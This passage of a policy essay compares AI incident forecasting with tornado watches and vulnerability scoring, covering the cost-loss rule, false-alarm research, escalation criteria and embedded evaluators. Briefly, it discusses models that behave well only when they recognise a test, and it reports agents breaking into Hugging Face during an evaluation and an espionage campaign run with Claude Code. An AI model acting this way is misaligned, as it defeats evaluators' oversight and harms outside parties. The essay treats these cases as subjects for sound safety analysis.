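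EPSS bases its forecasts almost entirely on conditions. Its inputs include the maker of the software, the type of weakness, whether attack code is public, and how much people are discussing the flaw online. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) describes the third version. The researchers used a year of past data to train a series of decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors of the ones before it. They then made forecasts using only the information available as of 1 December 2022 and compared them with the attacks that security sensors recorded over the next 30 days.

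They ran the same test on older versions and on the usual severity score, which rates flaws from 0 to 10 but doesn't predict attacks. For each method, they chose the threshold that best balanced hits and false alarms.

| Method | Inputs | Share of all flaws selected | Hit rate | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of at least 9.7 | – | 13.7% | 32% | 94% |
| EPSS version 1 | 16 | 2.9% | 31% | 57% |
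| EPSS version 2 | Over 1,000 | 4.0% | 45% | 55% |
| EPSS version 3 | 1,477 | 3.5% | 68% | 22% |

The probabilities in version 3 were also close to the observed frequencies, with a Brier score of 0.0162. Attackers targeted about 4% of all flaws that month. Assigning every flaw that base rate would have given a Brier score of about 0.039, so the skill of EPSS was about 0.58, compared with roughly 0.05 to 0.13 for same-day storm outlooks.

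That comparison makes EPSS look better than it should, because predicting that an attack will continue is much easier than predicting where a new tornado will form. EPSS's test included old flaws that attackers were already using, and attackers keep returning to the same ones. Attackers hit 53% of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited ones again that month.

The fifth and latest version came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* gives its accuracy as 0.633, on a scale where random ranking scores about 0.025 and perfect ranking scores 1. The fourth version scored 0.514 on the same data from May 2026. Empirical Security tested its own model. The announcement doesn't give a hit rate or a false alarm ratio.

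*Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) reports an independent, harder test of the fourth version. It considered only flaws that were 30 days old and not yet on the government's list, selected the 5% with the highest EPSS scores, and checked which flaws joined the list over the next 180 days. For flaws published from mid-March to December 2025, the selection included 16 of the 40 that joined, compared with 2 expected from a random choice and 5 from the severity score. For flaws from early 2026, it included 3 of 11, and the severity score caught 4. (Many flaws had the same severity score, so a different rule for breaking ties could have changed that 4 to anything from 1 to 5.) EPSS scores therefore contain information about new attacks, but the top 5% missed more than half of the flaws that joined the list.

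*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) is more critical of EPSS. Of 1,226 flaws on the government's list, only 19.9% had ever had an EPSS score of 0.5 or more before they were added, and 22.4% had no score at all. The missing scores are a weakness of EPSS, but the low scores are weaker evidence against it, because a calibrated forecaster of rare events will often give low probabilities to events that then happen. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 100,000 flaws a 1% chance of attack, about 1,000 of them will be attacked despite their low scores. The study also covers only versions of EPSS from before 2025.

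A member of the EPSS working group raises two other concerns on the website of CERT/CC, a software security centre, about how opaque the model is and where its data comes from. EPSS also can't help until someone publishes the flaw. In Garrity's data for the first half of 2026, attackers exploited 23% of the newly exploited flaws on or before the day of publication, as they did with the PHP flaws.

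Attackers could respond to the scores by switching to flaws with low scores, expecting defenders to leave those for later, but probably not many have. When the fourth version replaced the third in 2025, Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* acknowledged that the third had become slightly less accurate over two years. Attackers avoiding high scores could have caused that, and so could ordinary changes in software and data. But if many attackers had been avoiding high scores, accuracy should have fallen a lot. Attackers probably keep using high-scoring flaws because the public attack code that raises a flaw's score also saves them weeks of work.

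EPSS forecasts attempts to exploit a flaw, whether or not they succeed, so precautions don't turn a correct forecast into a false alarm. But this also means a high EPSS score is not a forecast of harm. The millions of attempts on the PHP flaws would have made a high score correct, even though most of them failed.

An AI model that recognises tests might be harder to forecast than a criminal, because it loses almost nothing by behaving well in them. Permissions and network connections are a better basis for a forecast than test results, because a model can't change them just by behaving well. This holds only if someone checks them independently, since a company has a reason to describe its permissions as narrow if reporting broad ones would lead to an unwelcome forecast.

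### Common harms, cyber incidents and unprecedented catastrophe

The five premises hold to very different degrees for different kinds of incident.

| Premise | Common harms | Cyber incidents | Unprecedented catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood causes | Partly | Mostly, for familiar kinds of attack | Poorly |
| Observable conditions | Yes, for the company | Many are public | Some, but not a model's motives |
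| Enough events | Yes | Yes for attempts, few for attacks run mainly by AI | No |
| Stable link | No, but quick to re-estimate | Changes over months or years | Unknown |
| No reaction | Mostly | No, but adaptation has been slow | No, if a misaligned model is the cause |

Condition-based forecasts are best suited to common harms. Mengesha and colleagues' estimate of chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2025 works out to about 230,000 a week in the United States. A company that reviewed a random sample of a few thousand each week could check its forecasts and correct them soon after every update, even without a good theory of why the model fails. The main obstacle is that only the company can see the conversations.

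The analogy with meteorology holds well enough to use now for some cyber incidents. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) beats the base rate by a wide margin, its developers retrain it as attackers and software change, and outsiders can check it. But its record covers only attempts to exploit known flaws, mostly by people, so it doesn't show that anyone can predict when an AI agent will break out of a test environment or run most of an espionage campaign. Forecasters have only a handful of such cases, and each had an unusual feature that the next may lack.

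The analogy with meteorology mostly fails for an unprecedented catastrophe. Forecasters could manage with either a good theory or a long record of events, but here they have neither. An annual chance of 0.1% might be the best available judgement, but nobody alive today will be able to show that it should have been 0.2%.

Forecasters can still predict whether the conditions will be present by a certain date, and score those forecasts. They can also measure how often each safeguard fails, and analyse partial failures to identify which safeguards were the only ones preventing serious harm. At Duane Arnold, that analysis identified the reliance on two generators as a major weakness, although the generators had not failed.

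## When to issue a watch and what it should set in motion

A 2% chance of a serious accident may justify paying an extra pharmacist for three months but not delaying the whole project for that long. Meteorologists and economists use the cost-loss rule to work out which precautions a forecast justifies.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L if the event happened. Anyone who takes the precaution pays C for certain. Anyone who doesn't has a chance p of losing L, so their expected loss is p × L. The precaution is worth its cost when p × L is greater than C, or

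p > C / L

L includes only the loss that the precaution would prevent. If extra monitoring stops half of all accidents, only half of the damage counts.

Take a hospital where all four enabling conditions are present, again with invented numbers. A serious incident would do $5 million of damage, including a money value for the harm to patients. For $20,000 a quarter, a pharmacist could check the agent's riskiest orders and prevent half of the incidents. Postponing the agent's release by a quarter would cost $400,000 and prevent all of them in that quarter. The thresholds are:

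- Extra monitoring: 20,000 / 2,500,000 = 0.8%
- Postponing the release: 400,000 / 5,000,000 = 8%

At a 2% chance of an incident, the hospital should pay for the monitoring and go ahead with the release. Here is the expected cost of each choice, including any remaining accidents:

| Chance of an incident | Do nothing | Extra monitoring | Postpone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | $6,000 | $23,000 | $400,000 |
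| 2% | $100,000 | $70,000 | $400,000 |
| 10% | $500,000 | $270,000 | $400,000 |
| 20% | $1,000,000 | $520,000 | $400,000 |

At a 10% chance of an incident, postponing has a lower expected cost than doing nothing, but monitoring has a lower one still. For a hospital that can monitor, postponing costs $380,000 more than monitoring and would prevent an extra $2.5 million of damage if an incident occurred, so it is the best choice only when the chance of an incident is above 15.2% ($380,000 / $2.5 million).

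The 0.12% in the top row is the base rate from the first section. A hospital that knew only that rate would never pay for monitoring. Where all four conditions are present, going without monitoring is a mistake that costs an average of $30,000 a quarter.

Monitoring cuts the 2% chance of an incident to 1%, so a hospital that pays for it will have no incident in a quarter 99% of the time. These false alarms don't mean the forecast was wrong. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) cites an argument by Roulston and Smith that a yes-or-no forecast contains a hidden assumption about how many false alarms people will tolerate. A probability lets each user decide how many to tolerate.

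Under this rule, the threshold for acting depends on how much of the damage the decision-maker bears. If patients and insurers bear 90% of it, the hospital's threshold for monitoring rises from 0.8% to 8%, so it will do nothing when the risk is 2%. An AI company that delays a model has the same problem, because it pays for the delay while the public gets most of the benefit.

The rule is also much less helpful for catastrophes. If a delay costing $100 million would prevent a $1 trillion loss, the threshold is 0.01%. Nobody can show whether the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe is above or below that.

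### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

The cost-loss rule treats each decision separately, so C doesn't include the harm a false alarm does if it makes people ignore the next forecast. Tornado researchers have studied for years whether false alarms have this effect, and they still disagree.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. It found 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more injuries where the local false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, other things being equal. This is a large effect, but the study had no data on whether people took shelter, and areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways the analysis did not capture.

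In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 households in 17 places within a month of a tornado or tornado warning. When a county's false alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a household had taken any protective action were 18% lower.

But about 65% of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed thought false alarms were very rare in their area, when the actual false-alarm ratio was over 50% in most of the areas. People's impressions of the ratio did not predict what they did either. It is hard to see how false alarms that people hadn't noticed could have made them less likely to act on a warning. Everyone in a county has the same actual ratio, so the 804 interviews provide at most 17 different values to compare. The response rate was only 11%, and the researchers themselves urge significant caution.

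Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States online in 2016 and found no significant link between a county's false alarm ratio and protective action. Their published figures imply that a 10-point rise in the ratio would change the odds of acting by between −6% and +15%, which excludes the 18% drop in the telephone study. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to act, perhaps because those who follow warnings closely tend both to believe this and to act. The survey relied on what people remembered doing. Most of the counties also had very high ratios (the average was about 87%), so it provides little evidence about places where false alarms are rare.

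For *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency* (2022), Demuth, Vickery and colleagues interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that killed 16 people in Georgia on one day in January 2017. Forecasters had issued more than 25 tornado warnings for the region that day. The survivors had followed the threat closely, but many had nowhere safe to go. Most of the deaths were in two mobile-home parks without storm shelters. Such a small group of survivors can't show how common complacency is, but their accounts suggest that some people fail to take shelter because none is available.

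Together, the studies make some false alarm effect plausible, though their findings differ on its size and even on whether it exists. The possibility is a reason to avoid careless alarms, but not a strong enough reason to withhold a forecast when an easy precaution would be worth taking.

### From households to companies and governments

These studies are about warnings, which give people minutes to act. Tornado watches, by contrast, had no direct effect on casualties but helped save lives as part of the warning process, according to a later book by Simmons and Sutter quoted in a TraderPlanet post. An AI watch might likewise help mainly by preparing organisations to notice an incident and respond.

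The effect is unlikely to be the same size for companies. A family that shelters unnecessarily loses half an hour, while a company that delays a product for a month may lose customers to a competitor, so it could stop heeding watches much sooner. But a company can employ someone to read the evidence behind a watch and check the issuer's record, which few families would do.

A hospital can't return to manual checks if it no longer has pharmacists who know how to do them, a problem much like the lack of shelters in Georgia. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a discussion among 36 experts at the Athens Roundtable, a conference held in London in December 2025. It reports that many organisations have never tested their incident plans, and recommends regular drills.

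Explaining a false alarm probably helps too. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable forecast that didn't come true, and 35% described a warning without good cause. The UCL Warning Research Centre advises in a 2023 briefing that transparency can reduce scepticism. If a watch ends without an incident, the issuer should therefore say publicly whether the enabling conditions were present.

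### Triggers for international escalation

Some AI events warrant a response before anyone is hurt. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) introduces eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs international coordination. Users apply the criteria by following a flowchart to one of three results: escalate, alert or discard.

Three kinds of event lead to immediate escalation without proof of harm: an AI system helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone steals a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a system. This follows the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues argue that such triggers are justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both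 the danger and the harm.

They applied the criteria to ten incidents. They classed five as "escalate", including the espionage campaign that used Claude Code, and two as alerts, including an exposed database from which security researchers had obtained 1.5 million access tokens. They discarded the other three, including an alleged ricin plot in India in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

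The hardest cases were those in which each individual harm is small. At the peak, users of the image generator Grok were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. The flowchart led to escalation only after the researchers treated the images as a single cluster. Even then, no single category of harm reached level 4 on their severity scale, the level the flowchart requires, so the result depended on their judgement of the cluster as a whole.

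The test has two further limits. The same team wrote the criteria and applied them, and other assessors might have decided differently. All ten cases were known or alleged incidents, so the test can't show how often the criteria would raise a false alarm in an ordinary month.

These triggers respond to events, whereas a watch depends on conditions. Gomez and colleagues considered including a system's autonomy and operating environment but left both out. Omitting them is reasonable for sorting incidents after they happen, but a forecaster needs this information.

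One proposal from Gomez and colleagues is very useful for watches. They suggest handling continuing harms, such as chatbots worsening users' mental health, the way banks handle fraud. Banks expect some fraud every month and escalate only when losses exceed a set tolerance. For continuing harms, the trigger would be an abnormal change in the rate.

An issuer could follow a similar rule and issue a watch only when the probability is high enough to make some precaution worthwhile and clearly above its usual level. This would avoid the permanent watch that the espionage case would have produced. If the probability is high all year, the remedy is permanent safeguards.

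### What a watch should state

A usable watch has to be specific enough for a hospital to act on and for a critic to score. Here is a fictional example with invented numbers:

| Item | Fictional watch |
|---|---|
| Type of incident | An AI agent's wrong medication order contributes to a death or an admission to intensive care. Near misses don't count. |
| Systems covered | One vendor's agent at the 60 hospitals where it can change orders without approval |
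| Period | 1 to 31 March |
| Probability | 33% for at least one incident in the group, compared with a usual 2%. About 0.7% for each hospital. |
| Conditions present | Capability, access and autonomy, according to the vendor's logs. Weak oversight, according to an inspection in February. |
| Suggested steps | A pharmacist checks all orders for insulin, opioids and warfarin. Hospitals give the agent no new permissions. |
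| Expiry | 31 March, or earlier if the vendor restores approval for every order. Any renewal needs a new assessment. |
| Scoring | On 30 June, an outside panel checks the hospitals' incident reports and publishes the Brier score next to the score for the usual 2%. |

Each hospital needs the 0.7% to make its own decision. A month of monitoring costs about $6,700 at the earlier price, so the threshold is about 0.27%, and the extra checks are worthwhile. The 33% is more useful for scoring because it will come true or fail much sooner. (It assumes independent incidents and would be lower if they cluster.)

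The outcome of a single watch can't show whether 33% was the right probability. The issuer should publish a probability every month, whether or not it issues a watch, so that its record includes quiet months and missed incidents. It should also record which hospitals followed the suggested steps, so that analysts can compare them with those that didn't.

The suggested steps should take little effort and be easy to reverse. Switching the agent off is disruptive, so it should usually wait for evidence that something is going wrong. The Future Society recommends "circuit breakers" for this, modelled on the automatic trading halts that stock exchanges use when prices swing sharply. A hospital might decide in advance to suspend the agent if a pharmacist rejects three dangerous orders in a day, which would be closer to a tornado warning than to a watch because it responds to signs of actual trouble.

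### Precaution or reaction

The experts in London disagreed about whether to act before any harm occurs. Supporters of precaution argued that organisations should anticipate plausible incidents before they deploy a system, because some harms can't be undone and can spread quickly. Opponents replied that such requirements can be burdensome, speculative and hard to defend politically. The Future Society's recommendations lean towards precaution, although it says they don't represent a consensus.

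The cost-loss rule resolves part of this dispute. Both sides could accept adding a pharmacist for a month even when the probability of an incident is fairly low, and still require much stronger evidence before a ban. Speculation is also a weaker objection to a watch that expires in 30 days and is publicly scored than to a permanent rule. The two sides still disagree about irreversible catastrophes, where waiting for evidence could be fatal.

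### Who could issue it

Whoever issues a watch needs data from inside AI companies. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers can see most hazards but have the least incentive to report them. Developers can also miss incidents that their own systems cause. Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), an opinion article by a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recounts how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. The agents took more than 17,000 actions, and OpenAI did not realise for several days that they were responsible.

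Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that testing a finished model from outside would not have helped, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

Two companies gave outside evaluators more access in the autumn of 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto the team's conclusions, but it can require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

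Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms of OpenAI's November agreements with outside evaluators.

| Evaluator | Company | Access |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people with company equipment, workspace and internal tools |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, with defined limits, covering training, evaluations and internal use |
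| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks on site, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests |

Apollo Research also obtained the right to explain the limits of its work publicly, which would help readers judge how much to trust a "present" or "absent" rating in a watch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears to be much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but also says the agreements fall short of Altman's promise.

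Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to relying on METR at all, arguing that it has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. These are serious objections to making METR the sole issuer of watches, but weaker ones to using its findings as one source of data, since an outsider that isn't fully independent can still check whether a monitor works.

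Government safety institutes have the technical skill, but The Future Society notes that they depend on companies' voluntary cooperation and lack enforcement powers. For forecasting, the dependence on cooperation is the bigger problem, because companies could stop sharing data after an unwelcome watch. Forecasters can work without enforcement powers, as the Storm Prediction Center does when it issues watches without the authority to close schools.

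The former CISA head proposes a weekly council of AI companies and security officials that would send a classified assessment to one senior White House official. That official could order more tests or convene an emergency response. Meeting weekly and making one official responsible are good features, but outsiders couldn't score the accuracy of a classified forecast.

The Future Society also recommends centres that collect sensitive reports from many companies and share anonymised versions, as the cybersecurity industry does. Such a centre would probably be the best body to issue a watch. Evaluators inside the companies could rate the conditions, the centre could combine the ratings into a probability, and regulators and users could decide how to respond. The centre would need a legal right to the data, or at least long contracts, because pilots of six weeks or four months can't support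 a monthly forecast.

### Political pressure, secrecy and attackers

Officials might press the issuer to suppress a watch before an election or a product launch, or to issue one that embarrasses a rival. They could also demand fewer false alarms, as official inquiries did after the Joplin tornado. False alarms then fell, but so did the hit rate. The best protection is to fix the threshold in advance and publish a probability on the same day every month. Anyone who wanted to suppress a watch would then have to change a number that the issuer must later defend. If a company stops providing data, the issuer should say so publicly and rate the affected conditions as unknown.

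Secrecy is harder to deal with. Anthropic says that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive. It told METR that its redactions in November were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. A watch can leave out most such details, because a hospital needs the probability and the list of conditions, not a model's training methods. Readers would have to trust the ratings at first, but a scored record can gradually replace some of that trust, at least for incidents that happen often enough.

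If a forecast has to stay secret, the issuer can deposit it with an independent body on the day it is made and publish it a year later. The forecast can then still be scored, but this doesn't help people who needed it at the time.

A watch might also show attackers where to strike. Gomez and colleagues judged a similar risk in their own work to be low because the rules they criticise are already public. A live watch is riskier because it may reveal an unguarded system that attackers don't know about. The PHP maintainers dealt with this risk by getting fixes to the largest web hosts before announcing the flaws.

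An issuer could do the same, sending details privately to the affected organisations and naming only the sector in public. If a fix is available, or attackers have started to use the weakness, secrecy mostly hurts the defenders. In the remaining cases, the issuer should keep the whole watch private until the organisations have had time to act, then include it in the public score.
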